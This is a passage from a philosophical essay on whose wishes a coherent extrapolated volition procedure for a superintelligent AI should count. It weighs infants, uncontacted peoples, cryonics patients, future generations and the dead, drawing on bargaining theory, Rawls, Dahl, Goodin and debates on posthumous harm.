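The commenter calls these a tiny fraction of the plausible alternatives and doesn't think any of them is a strong focal point. The choice matters a lot for powerless people. Alice's rule includes infants and uncontacted peoples, but cryonics patients only if they count as living. Dennis's rule includes all three groups without anyone having to decide whether the patients are dead. Bob's rule might leave out very young infants, if their wishes are too unformed to extrapolate. Carol's rule gives powerless people almost nothing.

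The commenter adds that if the purpose is to avoid conflict, the natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Here the coalition argument counts against equal weights, which give nearly every researcher, investor and regulator an incentive to defect by taking away most of the influence they have now.

The commenter thinks AI will create so much wealth that nobody needs to fight over shares to have a happy, normal life. But many people also have wishes about what the rest of the world is like, and resources used to satisfy one of these wishes can't be used to satisfy another.

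I think the commenter asks slightly too much of a focal point. It only has to stand out enough for people to expect one another to choose it, even if other options are also reasonable. Alice's rule stands out more than Dennis's or Evelyn's, which require the AI to guess the wishes of people who aren't there for it to study. Carol's is a stronger alternative, because it is close to leaving things as they are.

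Another rival, missing from the commenter's list, is equal weight for every living adult. This rule is familiar because almost all national elections work roughly this way. If the builders asked a thousand people for the obvious way to include everyone in a decision, many would presumably answer "one person, one vote" and assume that toddlers don't vote. The simple-boundary reply is therefore weaker for children than it looks. Voters have long lived with age limits, even though these are arguably arbitrary in a way that birth isn't.

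The reply works better for uncontacted peoples. Both "everyone alive" and "every living adult" include their adults, and an exception for people who have never heard of AI would be hard to define and awkward to defend. The reply works badly for cryonics patients, because the simplest boundary is the one the law already draws between the living and the dead, and the law counts them as dead. Including those who are "retrievable" complicates the boundary, since someone has to decide which patients qualify.

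The benefit of simplicity also has to outweigh the loss from including more people. Suppose that A and B's agreement is certain to hold if they let C in but might collapse if they start arguing about whom to exclude. In a collapse, each of them would fall from 0.5 to 0.3, a loss of 0.2. Letting C in would lose each of them 0.067, a third as much. So they should let C in if excluding C would bring more than a one-in-three chance of collapse.

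The one-third comes from C being one of three people at the table. In general, if everyone shares the surplus equally, a selfish coalition gains by excluding powerless people unless the chance of collapse is larger than their share of the seats. Children under 15 are about a quarter of humanity, so the coalition would include them only if the chance of collapse were above 25%. Uncontacted peoples are a minute fraction, so the coalition would give up very little by including them, and even a tiny risk of collapse would be reason enough to do so.

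The best argument for a simple boundary may be that demands to change it would never end. As one participant in the LessWrong thread pointed out, vegans might insist on including animals, longtermists future people, and ancestor worshippers their great-great-grandparents. If each group refuses to join until it gets its way, the powerful will do what they like. This is a strong reason to stop somewhere, and it also makes reopening a boundary that people have already accepted risky. But it isn't a reason to include children in the first place, because "every living adult" is an equally definite place to stop.

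### Philosophers on people too weak to bargain

Habryka separates the coalition argument from morality, but some philosophers have thought that justice itself depends on what people can do for or to one another. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist, or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks that we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but that the rules of justice wouldn't restrain us. They couldn't own property, for example, because they could keep only what we let them keep.

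Hume's reason is that justice exists because it is useful. People of roughly equal strength who have to share limited goods all do better if they respect one another's property. Where one side has nothing to fear or gain from the other, rules of justice have no purpose.

Hume never says we may be cruel to the weak. He thinks sympathy is a real and powerful part of human nature, and most infants do survive because of their parents' love rather than their own bargaining power. But he goes on to say that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians tempted them to imagine that they owed the Indians no justice, and that they threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Hume evidently thinks they were wrong about the Indians. The example should also worry anyone who would rely on gentleness to protect the weak, since the Europeans who decided that justice didn't apply stopped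 being gentle too. Uncontacted peoples, who are also much weaker than the societies around them, could be treated the same way.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) builds a moral theory from bargaining. For Gauthier, moral rules are the constraints that rational people would accept because everyone who accepts them does better than they would without cooperation. Instead of Nash's bargaining rule, he uses one under which people make equal concessions relative to the most they could claim. If C could claim a part of the whole surplus, this rule would give the same 0.433, 0.433 and 0.133. But Gauthier lets people claim only from a surplus they help to produce, so C can claim nothing. He accepts this consequence and says that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality of mutual benefit.

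Gauthier can give two replies on behalf of powerless people. The first is that today's adults will eventually need today's children to work, pay taxes and look after them, so it makes sense to treat children as future partners. This is a good reply in ordinary politics, but a value-setting procedure could undermine it. If a superintelligent AI does the work and fixes society's aims before the children grow up, the adults may never need them.

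The other is a condition that Gauthier adapts from John Locke and places on the starting point of any bargain. It forbids improving one's own position by making someone else worse off than they would have been in one's absence. An uncontacted people would still have their forest and their way of life if everyone else vanished, so the rest of us may not enrich ourselves by taking these away. This protection could be valuable to them, but it gives them no share in anything new.

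This condition protects infants and cryonics patients much less. Without the adults, an infant would die within days and a cryonics patient would thaw, so almost anything the adults do for them counts as an improvement. Gauthier also thinks the condition makes sense only where people have a prospect of cooperating, so it might not protect even an uncontacted people.

Allen Buchanan criticizes the whole approach in "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990). Reciprocity theories say that people have claims of justice only if they can contribute to cooperation. Subject-centred theories base a person's claims on features such as their needs or their capacity to lead a life, whether or not they are useful to anyone. Buchanan argues that reciprocity theories overlook how far people's ability to contribute depends on the kind of cooperation everyone else has chosen. Someone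 who can't read can be a competent worker in a farming village but may be unemployable in an office. If the choice of a scheme can turn people into non-contributors, we need to ask whether that choice was just, and a theory that applies only to contributors can't be used to judge that.

Infants are helpless in a negotiation because it requires speech and threats. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) requires neither. But if its builders first negotiate over whose volition to extrapolate, they exclude infants by choosing a method that infants can't use.

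A defender of reciprocity could answer that schemes which include more people also impose burdens, and that the people who bear those burdens should decide whether to accept them. On this view, an office can't be expected to become a farm just to include more people. But this lets those who are already contributing choose the scheme, which is the arrangement Buchanan objects to. The defender's better point is that Buchanan's reason for including an infant doesn't appeal to powerful people's own advantage, and some of them may not care about any other kind of reason.

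T. M. Scanlon bases morality on agreement without bargaining. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if any principles that permit it are ones somebody could reasonably reject. Being able to cause trouble doesn't make a person's reasons for rejecting a principle any better. For those who can't assess reasons themselves, Scanlon suggests imagining a trustee who considers what could be said on their behalf. He also regards infancy as a stage in the life of someone who will normally become able to reason, so a wrong to an infant is a wrong to that person.

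The adults of an uncontacted people don't need a trustee in this sense, because they can reason as well as anyone. They are absent, but Scanlon's test depends on what they could reasonably reject, whether or not anyone has consulted them. A cryonics patient who can be revived is presumably like someone in a coma, and a trustee could speak for them.

Scanlon compares individual people's complaints instead of adding them up. In the society of 70 adults and 30 children, including the children reduces each adult's share of influence from 1.43% to 1%, while leaving them out reduces each child's share from 1% to zero. If influence is what matters, a child's trustee has the stronger complaint, although the adults as a group lose as much influence as the children gain.

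It is less clear that the trustee should insist on direct inclusion. Scanlon's trustee looks after someone's interests, and might accept an adults-only base if it came with reliable guarantees of food, safety and education. The adults could argue that an infant has no views for them to ignore, and that guarantees protect her better than a guess about what she would want at forty. That might satisfy a newborn's trustee, but Ana's would be harder to satisfy, because she may one day want to leave her parents' religion and no guarantee of food or schooling would settle whether she could.

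## Moral reasons to include living people who have no power

Two of Yudkowsky's reasons for including powerless people don't depend on whether anyone could help or harm the project. One is fairness, which he calls not being a jerk. The other is that these people will live in the future the procedure shapes. Both reasons apply even to an orphan whose exclusion would offend nobody.

### Advice with the adviser's name deleted

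Yudkowsky uses "jerk" in a fairly specific sense. On Arbital he imagines a programmer who has the AI give everyone a volcano lair because the programmer thinks volcano lairs are neat. The programmer is being a jerk to everyone who doesn't want one, even though the motive isn't selfish. A programmer who extrapolates only their friends is likewise being a jerk to everybody else.

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky suggests a way to test for this. Suppose a man thinks he ought to own the whole world and calls any other arrangement unfair. Yudkowsky would listen to the man's advice about the AI only after deleting the man's name from it. The man would then have to recommend a general policy, and he would not want anyone to follow "give the world to whoever claims it" for somebody else's benefit.

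The essay then tries the test on people with sharply opposed values. It imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are writing a superintelligence and are afraid of getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in the same position. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They need advice that could save someone from errors he doesn't know he is making, and then they have to follow it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self and to extrapolate from everyone in the world, since they couldn't get him to extrapolate only from Muslims. Yudkowsky himself tries to follow the advice he would give the programmers.

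As an argument for including powerless people, this might run as follows:

1. A rule about whose wishes count is fair only if people would recommend it when they couldn't use it to favour themselves.
2. People who couldn't favour themselves wouldn't recommend a rule that leaves out powerless people.
3. The builders of the AI ought to use a fair rule.
4. So the builders ought not to leave out powerless people.

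The problem is the second premise. The rule "extrapolate every living adult" contains nobody's name, and Yudkowsky and the terrorists could recommend it to one another in good conscience because they are all adults. Removing names stops a person from favouring himself but still lets adults favour adults over children.

An infant loses nothing under the test by being unable to give advice, because the test discards whatever people say on their own behalf, and anyone can give general advice. She is at a disadvantage because all the advisers have something in common that she lacks. To cover her, the test would have to remove that too, so that advisers couldn't assume they were grown up, had heard of AI, or were even awake.

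### Not knowing who you will be

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or what position they will have. Gabriel applies this to AI and expects that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and to leave room for human control. More tentatively, he suggests they might insist that it benefit the worst off.

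The veil of ignorance covers an infant who has never been able to give advice, because nobody has to consult her. One adult can do all the reasoning, provided he takes seriously that he might turn out to be the infant. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would allow for the possibility that they were children, and would want others to act for them when they couldn't act for themselves.

It is less obvious that they would choose direct inclusion. In the earlier example of 70 adults and 30 children, if only adults are in the base, someone behind the veil has a 70% chance of getting 1.43% of the influence and a 30% chance of getting none, which averages 1%. If everyone is in the base, they get 1% for certain. A person who cared only about their average influence would have no reason to prefer either rule.

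People behind a veil of ignorance would prefer to include everyone if the harm of having no say is much greater than the benefit of having a slightly larger one. That seems likely when the result is permanent. But they would also want the procedure to work. If the AI's guesses about infants were so poor that they made the whole result less reliable, they might accept counting only adults, with strong guarantees for children. The veil argument therefore supports including powerless people unless doing so would make things noticeably worse for everyone, including them.

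Adults can also try a less abstract version, since they were all once children. Someone born in Alabama in 1953 can imagine that a value-setting procedure in 1955, when black passengers had to ride at the back of the bus, extrapolated only adults. Extrapolation might have cured those adults of their racism, but many people would still object to spending their lives under aims drawn entirely from them.

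Few adults have belonged to an uncontacted people, but the rest can imagine that a distant society they have never heard of is about to settle the world's future. They would presumably want that society to include them, and would not accept never having asked as a reason to leave them out.

Neither thought experiment settles who belongs in the group. A person behind the veil who might turn out to be a chimpanzee, or someone born in 2300, would want to include chimpanzees and future people too. The Arbital commenter who doubts that there is a focal point also doubts that "not being a jerk" picks out one rule. If he became dictator of the world tomorrow, people could justifiably object whether he divided all resources equally among living humans or left everything as it was. Fairness is a good reason to treat an infant the same as other people in the same position, but deciding who is in that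 position requires a further reason.

### Living with the result

Yudkowsky's other reason picks out such a group. Set out in the same way, it runs:

1. Very young children, uncontacted peoples and retrievable cryonics patients will live in the future that the procedure shapes.
2. So the procedure will affect their interests, probably more than any other decision in their lives.
3. Anyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
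4. So these people should have a say in the procedure.

The third premise is the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in Justinian's law code that what touches all must be approved by all. One common argument for it, set out by Bengtson (2020) in *Who Should Decide?*, is that people are entitled to an opportunity to protect their interests, and that when a democratic decision affects those interests, they have that opportunity only if they take part.

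The usual complaint about the principle is that it includes far too many people. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave it its best-known modern wording, had a friend in Latin America who said half seriously that his people should be able to vote in US elections. Robert Goodin accepts conclusions of this kind in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. Goodin avoids this circularity by counting everyone the decision could possibly affect, which would give practically everyone in the world a vote on practically everything. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he still holds that, in an ideal world, democracy would not limit who gets a vote.

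A town council could not give a say to everyone its decisions might affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on democracy points out that even buying a candy bar might affect poor people in South Asia, since the buyer could have sent them the money. Nobody could consult everyone about every such choice. But a value-setting procedure may happen only once, and it affects everybody, so including the whole world is much less of a problem there. Goodin concludes that roughly everyone should be included, and CEV starts from about the same group by default.

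Many philosophers prefer the narrower all-subjected principle, on which people should have a say in the decisions that bind them. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, thinks it generally better explains who should have a vote. A government's laws, backed by force if necessary, open some options to the people subject to them and close others. This puts people at risk of domination, and a vote gives them some protection. Pollution that drifts across a border affects the neighbours without subjecting them to the other country's laws.

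In a value-setting procedure, the two principles differ very little. Yudkowsky suggests that extrapolated humanity might choose a few background rules that would work like laws of nature. His example of such a rule today is that people age, weaken and die, which nobody can escape by emigrating. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin gives the example of Japan shortly before Commodore Perry's arrival, which was so closed that its decisions affected and bound the same people, so both principles would give the same electorate. A procedure for the whole world puts everyone in that position, including uncontacted peoples who now live largely beyond the reach of any state.

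In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini lists a third principle, that people who share national, social or cultural ties should decide together. This would probably leave out uncontacted peoples, but a lack of shared culture seems a poor reason to exclude people from a decision they will have to live with.

### Dahl's rule and its exceptions

Democracies don't give a vote to everyone subject to their laws. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) proposes a standard he calls the inclusion of adults, which covers everyone "except transients and persons proved to be incapable of caring for themselves". His argument begins with the principle that each person's good counts equally. He adds that no adults are so much better qualified than others that they should have complete authority over them, and that each adult is usually the best judge of his or her own good. He doesn't extend this last presumption to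 children, whose parents act as guardians. He allows exceptions among adults only after an independent finding, such as a court's, because people could easily abuse the power to exclude others.

Dahl's rule clearly includes the adults of an uncontacted people. They look after themselves, and anyone who wanted to exclude them would have to prove that they don't. Knowing nothing about AI doesn't disqualify them, since Dahl's remedy for badly informed citizens is better civic education, and extrapolation is an extreme form of such education. The rule excludes children and seems to exclude cryonics patients too, even if they count as alive.

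The exception for people who can't look after themselves makes sense when voters have to fill in their own ballots, but in CEV the AI supplies whatever knowledge and judgement a two-year-old lacks. Yudkowsky uses similar reasoning against giving more weight to wise and kind people. He argues that if even the best of us aren't good enough, the AI will have to extrapolate them further, and then it may as well extrapolate everyone.

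A defender of Dahl could reply that the AI can improve judgements an adult already has, but would have to make up an infant's. That may be true, but the objection is about whether the AI can find out what the infant would want. If it could, her present incompetence would no longer be a reason to ignore what she would want.

The reasoning behind Dahl's exception for transients supports including children. A tourist has to obey the law for only a week, so it seems reasonable that she can't vote on next year's laws. But most children will live under today's decisions for longer than the adults who make them.

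### Four hard cases

Suppose a six-month-old boy has a fatal illness and will die within a few weeks of the procedure. Yudkowsky's second reason doesn't cover him, because he won't be present in the future the procedure shapes. The all-affected principle covers him only to the extent that the procedure changes those few weeks. But if a superintelligent AI could cure him, he would have as much at stake as anyone, and whether it tries may depend on what people decide. This is Goodin's circle again, since nobody can tell whom the decision affects until they know what the decision is. On Goodin's version of the principle, the possibility of a cure is enough to include the boy.

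If no cure is possible, the boy's place in the base depends on fairness. A woman of ninety with the same prognosis stays in the base, and the AI extrapolates her wishes about a world she won't see. If the builders removed the boy because he was dying, they ought to remove her too. They could answer that she has wishes about her grandchildren's future and he has no such wishes. That difference is real, but it is unrelated to how long either of them will live, and healthy infants have no such wishes either.

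One might handle such cases by giving people different weights. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss weighting each person's vote in proportion to how much a decision affects their interests. The boy would then get very little weight. But if the stake is simply the number of years a person has left, a newborn who can expect 80 years would get eight times the weight of someone who can expect ten, and few people who want to include children would accept that. If AI greatly extended everyone's life, the gap between the newborn and the older person would shrink, but the boy would still get almost no weight unless the AI could save him.

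Suppose one girl is born two days before the procedure and another is born five days after it. They will live in the same future for about the same length of time, and the AI could learn about as much from either brain. The default base includes only the first girl. Both of Yudkowsky's moral reasons suggest that this is a mistake, or at least arbitrary.

Voting ages are arbitrary in the same way, but someone who turns 18 the day after an election can vote in the next one. If a value-setting procedure happens only once, the second girl never gets a chance. The builders could move the line to include her, perhaps to the point in pregnancy when a foetus could survive outside the womb. But any line will separate some people who are nearly alike, and birth is easy to check. That convenience may justify using birth as the line, but it doesn't show that the second girl has a weaker claim.

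The third case is a woman who has been in a coma for four years and has a 10% chance of waking up. She has adult wishes, and the AI may be able to read them from her brain if the damage isn't too severe, but she may never wake up to enjoy the result. Bengtson distinguishes two versions of the all-affected principle. The first covers only people whom a decision actually affects, so whether she should have a say depends on what happens to her later. The second covers everyone whom it possibly affects, so she should have a say now.

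The second version seems better, because nobody can wait for the outcome before running the procedure. Role reversal also favours including her quite strongly. Any of us could be in a coma when the procedure is run, and hardly anyone would want to lose their say because of it. Dahl's rule might exclude her after a court had examined her condition, but his reason for the exception is weak here because she has views of her own.

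Finally, suppose a healthy adult understands the project, thinks nobody should build such an AI, and asks the builders to leave her out. She will still live in the future, and both principles entitle her to a say. But she can be entitled to a say without having a duty to take part. In an election, she could choose not to vote, and nobody would cast a ballot on her behalf.

CEV could count a person without her cooperation, so its builders have to decide whether to respect a refusal. Under Yudkowsky's formula, the AI counts a desire only if the person wants it counted, which might allow her to withdraw entirely. It isn't clear what should happen if she refuses today but would agree after thinking longer. Yudkowsky says that when a human is helping a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's answer is final. He adds that genies need different precautions.

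Leaving out infants and people in comas because they never asked for a say would treat their inability to answer as a refusal.

### People who do not exist yet

Someone born in fifty years will live in the same future as today's infants, so the future-presence reason seems to include her too. If humanity lasts, future people will vastly outnumber everyone now alive. The all-subjected principle may also include them. Bengtson argues that present people can act paternalistically towards future people, and that this sometimes gives future people a claim to inclusion on that principle.

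In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote of trillions, quadrillions or octillions of future lives, which seem to outweigh the six billion people then alive. He nevertheless thought that at least some of the key decisions rightly belonged to the living, although future generations should be able to rethink them. If they can, they will have their say later. But a two-year-old could also have her say later. She has a better claim than future generations to be included from the start, mainly because she has to live under the first decisions while she waits.

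Another reply is that only agents can take part in a democracy. The philosopher Ben Saunders, whose view Bengtson describes, thinks democracy is about giving people equal inputs into decisions, so it can include only those who can provide an input. Neither future people nor infants can, so this argument can't justify including infants while excluding future people.

Bengtson argues that democracy is valuable because it is part of relating to one another as equals. On this view, we don't have the relevant social relations with people who will live long after us, so we needn't give them a say, even on climate policy. The case for including infants is stronger, since they already belong to a family and a society. But the argument gives little support for including uncontacted peoples, because they have hardly any social relations with the rest of us.

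The best reply is probably that future people don't exist yet. The AI can study an infant's brain, but not the brain of someone who will be born in fifty years. Who is born also depends on what people do in the meantime, because a slight change in when parents conceive would produce a different child. The procedure will therefore affect which people ever exist. If the AI extrapolated the people who would exist under one plan, it would be consulting a different group from the one that would exist under another plan.

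This reply distinguishes infants from distant generations without appealing to power or competence, and it doesn't exclude uncontacted peoples. It also doesn't exclude the girl due on Monday, who already exists and has a brain, so people who limit the base to those already born need some further reason, such as simplicity, to leave her out. Distant generations may still matter as much as living people, but the AI can't include them in the same way, so they will have to depend on some other kind of protection.

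### Protection without a say

Perhaps protection is all that anyone is owed. Miller argues that having an interest in a decision doesn't normally entitle a person to help make it. A selection committee should consider every job applicant fairly, but nobody thinks the applicants should sit on it. When firms bid for a government contract, their employees may have a lot of money at stake and still have no right to help choose the winner. People can generally demand only that those who decide give their interests due consideration.

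On this view, a value-setting procedure should give an infant's interests heavy weight, but it need not include her in the base. Scanlon's trustee for a newborn might accept this.

Miller's examples depend on an impartial decision-maker. The committee keeps applicants out because they would favour themselves, and its own members aren't applying for the job. But when a society sets its lasting values, everyone has a personal stake in the result. The adults have as much to gain as the children do, so if a personal stake disqualified people, it would disqualify the adults too.

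The examples are also stronger objections to the all-affected principle than to the all-subjected principle. Miller agrees that people should have a say in decisions that bind them and shape their whole lives, and setting a society's lasting values is one of the clearest cases of such a decision. He and Dahl have adults in mind, but an infant will be an adult for most of the time that the result binds her.

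Dahl's more practical answer is that people without a say have rarely received due consideration. He quotes John Stuart Mill, who asked in 1861 whether Parliament ever looked at a question through the eyes of a working man. Mill thought its members failed to see things from the workers' side, but he didn't think they deliberately sacrificed workers' interests. Goodin gives another example. In the run-up to Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, the *Poor Man's Guardian* expected that middle-class men, once free themselves, would help the poor gain their freedom. After they got the vote, many of them wanted to keep things as they were.

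This evidence applies directly to uncontacted adults, who resemble the excluded groups Dahl has in mind. It is weaker for children, whom Dahl leaves to guardians and whose parents usually try hard to see things from their side. Extrapolated adults should also know more about what excluded people want than the Parliament of 1861 knew about what workers wanted, but they might not act on that knowledge.

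But having a say may not protect people well either, as Cederborg's case of one man outweighed by billions suggests. Miller adds that giving a minority the vote may even provoke the majority into taking a harder line. A firm rule against taking uncontacted peoples' land would probably protect them better than a tiny share of the influence.

Bengtson and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen make a similar point about self-government. When democratic decisions cover more of people's lives, each voter gains a tiny amount of control over everyone else and loses a large amount over their own life. A single share in CEV would hardly make an infant self-governing, but the same is true of any adult. If the small size of a share were a good reason to leave the infant out, it would be a good reason to leave out each adult too. The remaining objection to excluding her is that it is unfair for the builders to give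 adults a share and not her, rather than that it denies her control.

There are also options between a full share and no say. Fung and Gray describe "passive" forms of influence, in which decision-makers have a duty to review how their choices affect people who can't vote on them. An AI could extrapolate Ana's wishes and show them to the extrapolated adults, who would have to consider her wishes but could overrule them. The adults would then at least know that she would want to leave her parents' religion. But they would still decide how much that mattered, even though they would have as much reason to favour their own wishes as she would to favour hers.

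## Leaving out the living and leaving out the dead

Like newborns, the dead can't speak for themselves, and CEV's default base leaves them out. Yudkowsky thinks this is much easier to defend than leaving out newborns. He writes on Arbital that ignoring the wishes of powerless people is "a lot more jerkish" if they are alive than if they are dead. He offers this as an intuition, and most people probably share it. But if no good reason supports it, the builders either owe the dead a say or owe infants less than it seems.

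### Leo Szilard and the newborn

Yudkowsky admits that some of his reasons for leaving out animals don't apply to dead humans. Their extrapolated wishes are less likely to be alien than those of mammals or extraterrestrials. Some of them also contributed, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about machines far cleverer than people and died in 2009. Yudkowsky instead argues on practical grounds that Szilard, for example, won't come back and rebuke anyone for leaving him out, and that a supermajority of the living can include him later if that would be nice or fair.

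The first point also applies to a newborn, who can't rebuke anyone or withdraw her support. Unlike Szilard, she will be able to when she is twenty, but by then the procedure will have set the society's values, and her anger won't harm the builders. It should trouble them only if they would mind having no good answer to give her, and that is a moral reason to include her.

The second point does favour Yudkowsky's ranking. A newborn lives under the first decisions while she waits for a say, but Szilard can wait a century without losing anything, as long as somebody keeps his letters. Waiting is riskier for the less famous dead. Much of the evidence about an ordinary woman who died last year is in her friends' memories and on a phone in a drawer, and it will disappear when the friends die and the phone is lost. An AI could save that evidence now and leave open what to do with it.

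Still, the living might never agree to include the dead. Adding Szilard alone would barely reduce their influence, but his admirers would have to explain why the man who cleaned his laboratory doesn't qualify. Including all the dead with equal weight would cut the living's share of influence from 100% to about 7%, and only very generous people would vote for that, however long they had thought about it.

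### Four possible differences

Perhaps the dead have a weaker claim because nothing can feel good or bad to them any more. This argument applies what philosophers call the experience requirement, the idea that nothing can benefit or harm people without changing their experience. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, surveys the arguments and gives a well-known counterexample from Thomas Nagel. A man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, but they are polite to his face and he never finds out. Many people think something bad has still happened to him.

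The requirement would also exclude too much. A value-setting procedure shapes thousands of years that nobody now alive will experience, unless AI greatly extends people's lives. If the AI counted a person's wishes only when that person would experience their fulfilment, it would have to ignore a living woman's hopes for her great-great-grandchildren as well as Szilard's hopes for humanity.

A second difference is that the dead won't have to live with the result. Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, imagines a country where people can leave a "perpetual vote" in their wills, which counts for the same party or cause in every future election. Lam thinks we have overwhelming moral reasons to reject this, the first being that present institutions can no longer benefit or harm the dead. If a society adopts one compulsory religion, a newborn may have to live under it for eighty years,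 while Szilard won't have to live under it at all.

This seems to be the best of the four reasons, though nobody applies it consistently to the living. The dying woman of ninety, for instance, stays in the base even though she won't live with the result. A defender could say she stays in only because removing her would be complicated and unpleasant, but most people would think she is owed more than that. If she is, then not living with the result weakens someone's claim but doesn't eliminate it.

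A third suggestion is that the dead, unlike newborns, have already had their share of influence. Szilard had a good deal, since he drafted the letter to President Roosevelt, signed by Einstein, that helped start the American atomic bomb project. But most dead people had far less. A woman who died in slavery in Virginia in 1790 had less say over her society than almost any adult has today. And nobody proposes giving a ninety-year-old who has voted all her life less weight than a student, though that would follow if past influence counted against people.

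The philosopher Tim Mulgan has designed a voting system that would make this idea precise. In *La democratie post mortem* (2003), each adult receives a fixed stock of ten votes to use at any elections they like. Votes left over when a person dies can go to a proxy, who may be bound by the dead person's instructions. Someone who has used all ten has had their share, whether they are alive or dead, but a woman who dies at 22 with nine left has not. Extended to children, the same reasoning would favour infants over everyone else, and would favour dead infants as much as living ones.

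Finally, most of the dead left too little behind for an AI to work out what they wanted. An AI can study a newborn's brain, but it might have only a few bones from a Bronze Age shepherd. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* notes that demographic data exist for less than 1% of the span of human existence. For most of that span, researchers don't know how many people there were, let alone what they hoped for.

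That is a strong practical reason not to extrapolate the shepherd. It doesn't apply to Szilard, who left letters, interviews and a book of short stories, or to anyone who died last week. The builders could include only the dead who left enough evidence, but until recently these were mostly rich men who could write. Leaving out all the dead at least treats them equally.

Only two of the differences considered here separate every dead person from every healthy infant. The dead will have no future experiences, and they will not live under the values that are set. Both are reasons to think that the dead have less at stake. Whether they have anything at stake depends on whether events after a person's death can be good or bad for that person.

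### Whether anything can be bad for the dead

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and when it has come we no longer exist. He was arguing against the fear of death, but Heathwood shows how the same reasoning extends to anything that happens afterwards, since harm needs a victim and there seems to be none once a person is dead.

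The American philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that the dead could be harmed. Suppose someone spreads vicious lies about him in a distant part of the country, and he never hears of it. Feinberg believed this would harm him, because he had an interest in having a good reputation as well as in not feeling hurt. If lies he never hears about can harm him while he is alive, it is hard to see why lies spread after his death could not.

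The remaining problem is when the harm happens. George Pitcher argued, and Feinberg later accepted, that the victim is the person who was once alive. In Heathwood's example, a man called Zed wants his family to cremate him, but they bury him instead. On Pitcher's view, the burial harms the living Zed, whose wish was going to fail.

Heathwood thinks the burial makes it true that Zed's wish was frustrated, without changing anything in the past, and compares this to a case about smoking. Mia announces that the cigarette she is smoking today will be her last, and in five years she smokes another. The later cigarette makes it true that today's was not her last, though it has no effect on anything that happens today. The comparison seems right, but it shows only that Zed had a frustrated wish while he was alive. Someone who thinks that only painful experiences are bad for people can agree with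 that and still deny that Zed was any worse off.

Ernest Partridge denied that the dead have interests. He thought an interest has to be somebody's, and that nothing that happens after a death can change the life before it. He accepted the awkward consequence for Feinberg's example that if the lies never affect the living man in any way, they don't harm him. But he didn't think that people may therefore slander the dead or ignore their wills. The living make plans that depend on others keeping promises after they are gone, so everyone has reason to maintain the practice of keeping such promises. Joan Callahan also denied that people can be harmed after death, and looked for other reasons to carry out their wishes.

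If Feinberg and Pitcher are right, ignoring what Szilard wanted for humanity could mean his life went slightly worse. If Partridge is right, nothing anyone does now matters to Szilard. But a woman alive today who might die before the procedure takes place has reason to want a rule that would still count her wishes. Partridge's view could therefore support including people in the extrapolation base if they die after the builders announce such a rule. It gives much less support to including the Bronze Age shepherd, who never relied on such a promise.

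Even if Feinberg is right, that may not do much to support counting the wishes of the dead about the far future. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who had a seemingly fatal disease, and strongly wanting her to recover. She does recover, but he never learns of it. It would be odd to say that her recovery made Parfit's own life go better, so he suggested that only desires about one's own life affect how well it goes. Zed's wish about his body passes this test. Szilard's wish for peace in the year 2500 probably fails it, but so does the same wish in someone alive today who will be dead by then. If the AI counts the living person's wish even though fulfilling it won't benefit her, it can't ignore Szilard's merely because he wouldn't benefit.

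Another difficulty is that people give little weight to wishes that a person no longer has. Richard Brandt gave the example of his six-year-old son, who wants to ride a roller-coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he has lost interest by then, nobody need arrange it, and the wishes of the dead might seem to have lapsed in the same way. One reply is that the boy wanted the ride only on condition that he would still want it when the day came, whereas Zed's wish to be cremated didn't depend on his still wanting it after his death. Heathwood is not convinced, because even if the boy had insisted at six that he should go whether or not he still wanted to, missing the ride doesn't seem bad for him.

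Others reply that the boy changed his mind and Zed didn't. Heathwood answers that if the boy had lost the wish through a blow to the head, we could still ignore it. The reply has a further problem for CEV, because extrapolation is supposed to allow for people changing their minds. Szilard died in the middle of the Cold War, and the AI would have to guess how sixty more years of history would have affected his opinions.

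Some dead people may have a claim of a different kind. Stemplowska argues in *Duties to the Dead* that the living can sometimes mitigate an injustice done to people who have since died, and therefore sometimes have a duty to do so. The woman who died in slavery would then have a much better claim than Szilard, though it might not be a claim to a say. If she most wanted freedom for her children, the living could do more for her by looking after her descendants than by counting her views alongside those of billions of others.

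### Votes for the dead

The most famous argument for giving the dead a vote is G. K. Chesterton's defence of tradition in *Orthodoxy* (1908). He wrote that tradition means giving votes to "the most obscure of all classes, our ancestors", and called it the democracy of the dead. Democrats object to disqualifying anyone by the accident of birth, and Chesterton thought they should object equally to the accident of death. If the dead are excluded, he argued, power belongs to a small oligarchy of people who "merely happen to be walking about". Taken literally, that description also excludes babies, who can't yet walk.

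Chesterton wanted people to take old customs and beliefs seriously because so many ordinary people had held them. He wasn't proposing actual ballots for the dead. CEV already does this to some extent, since the living have absorbed a great deal from their ancestors and bring it into the base. But a tradition is a poor record of what all the dead wanted, because it contains what later generations chose to keep and may reflect the slave-owner's wishes more than the slave's.

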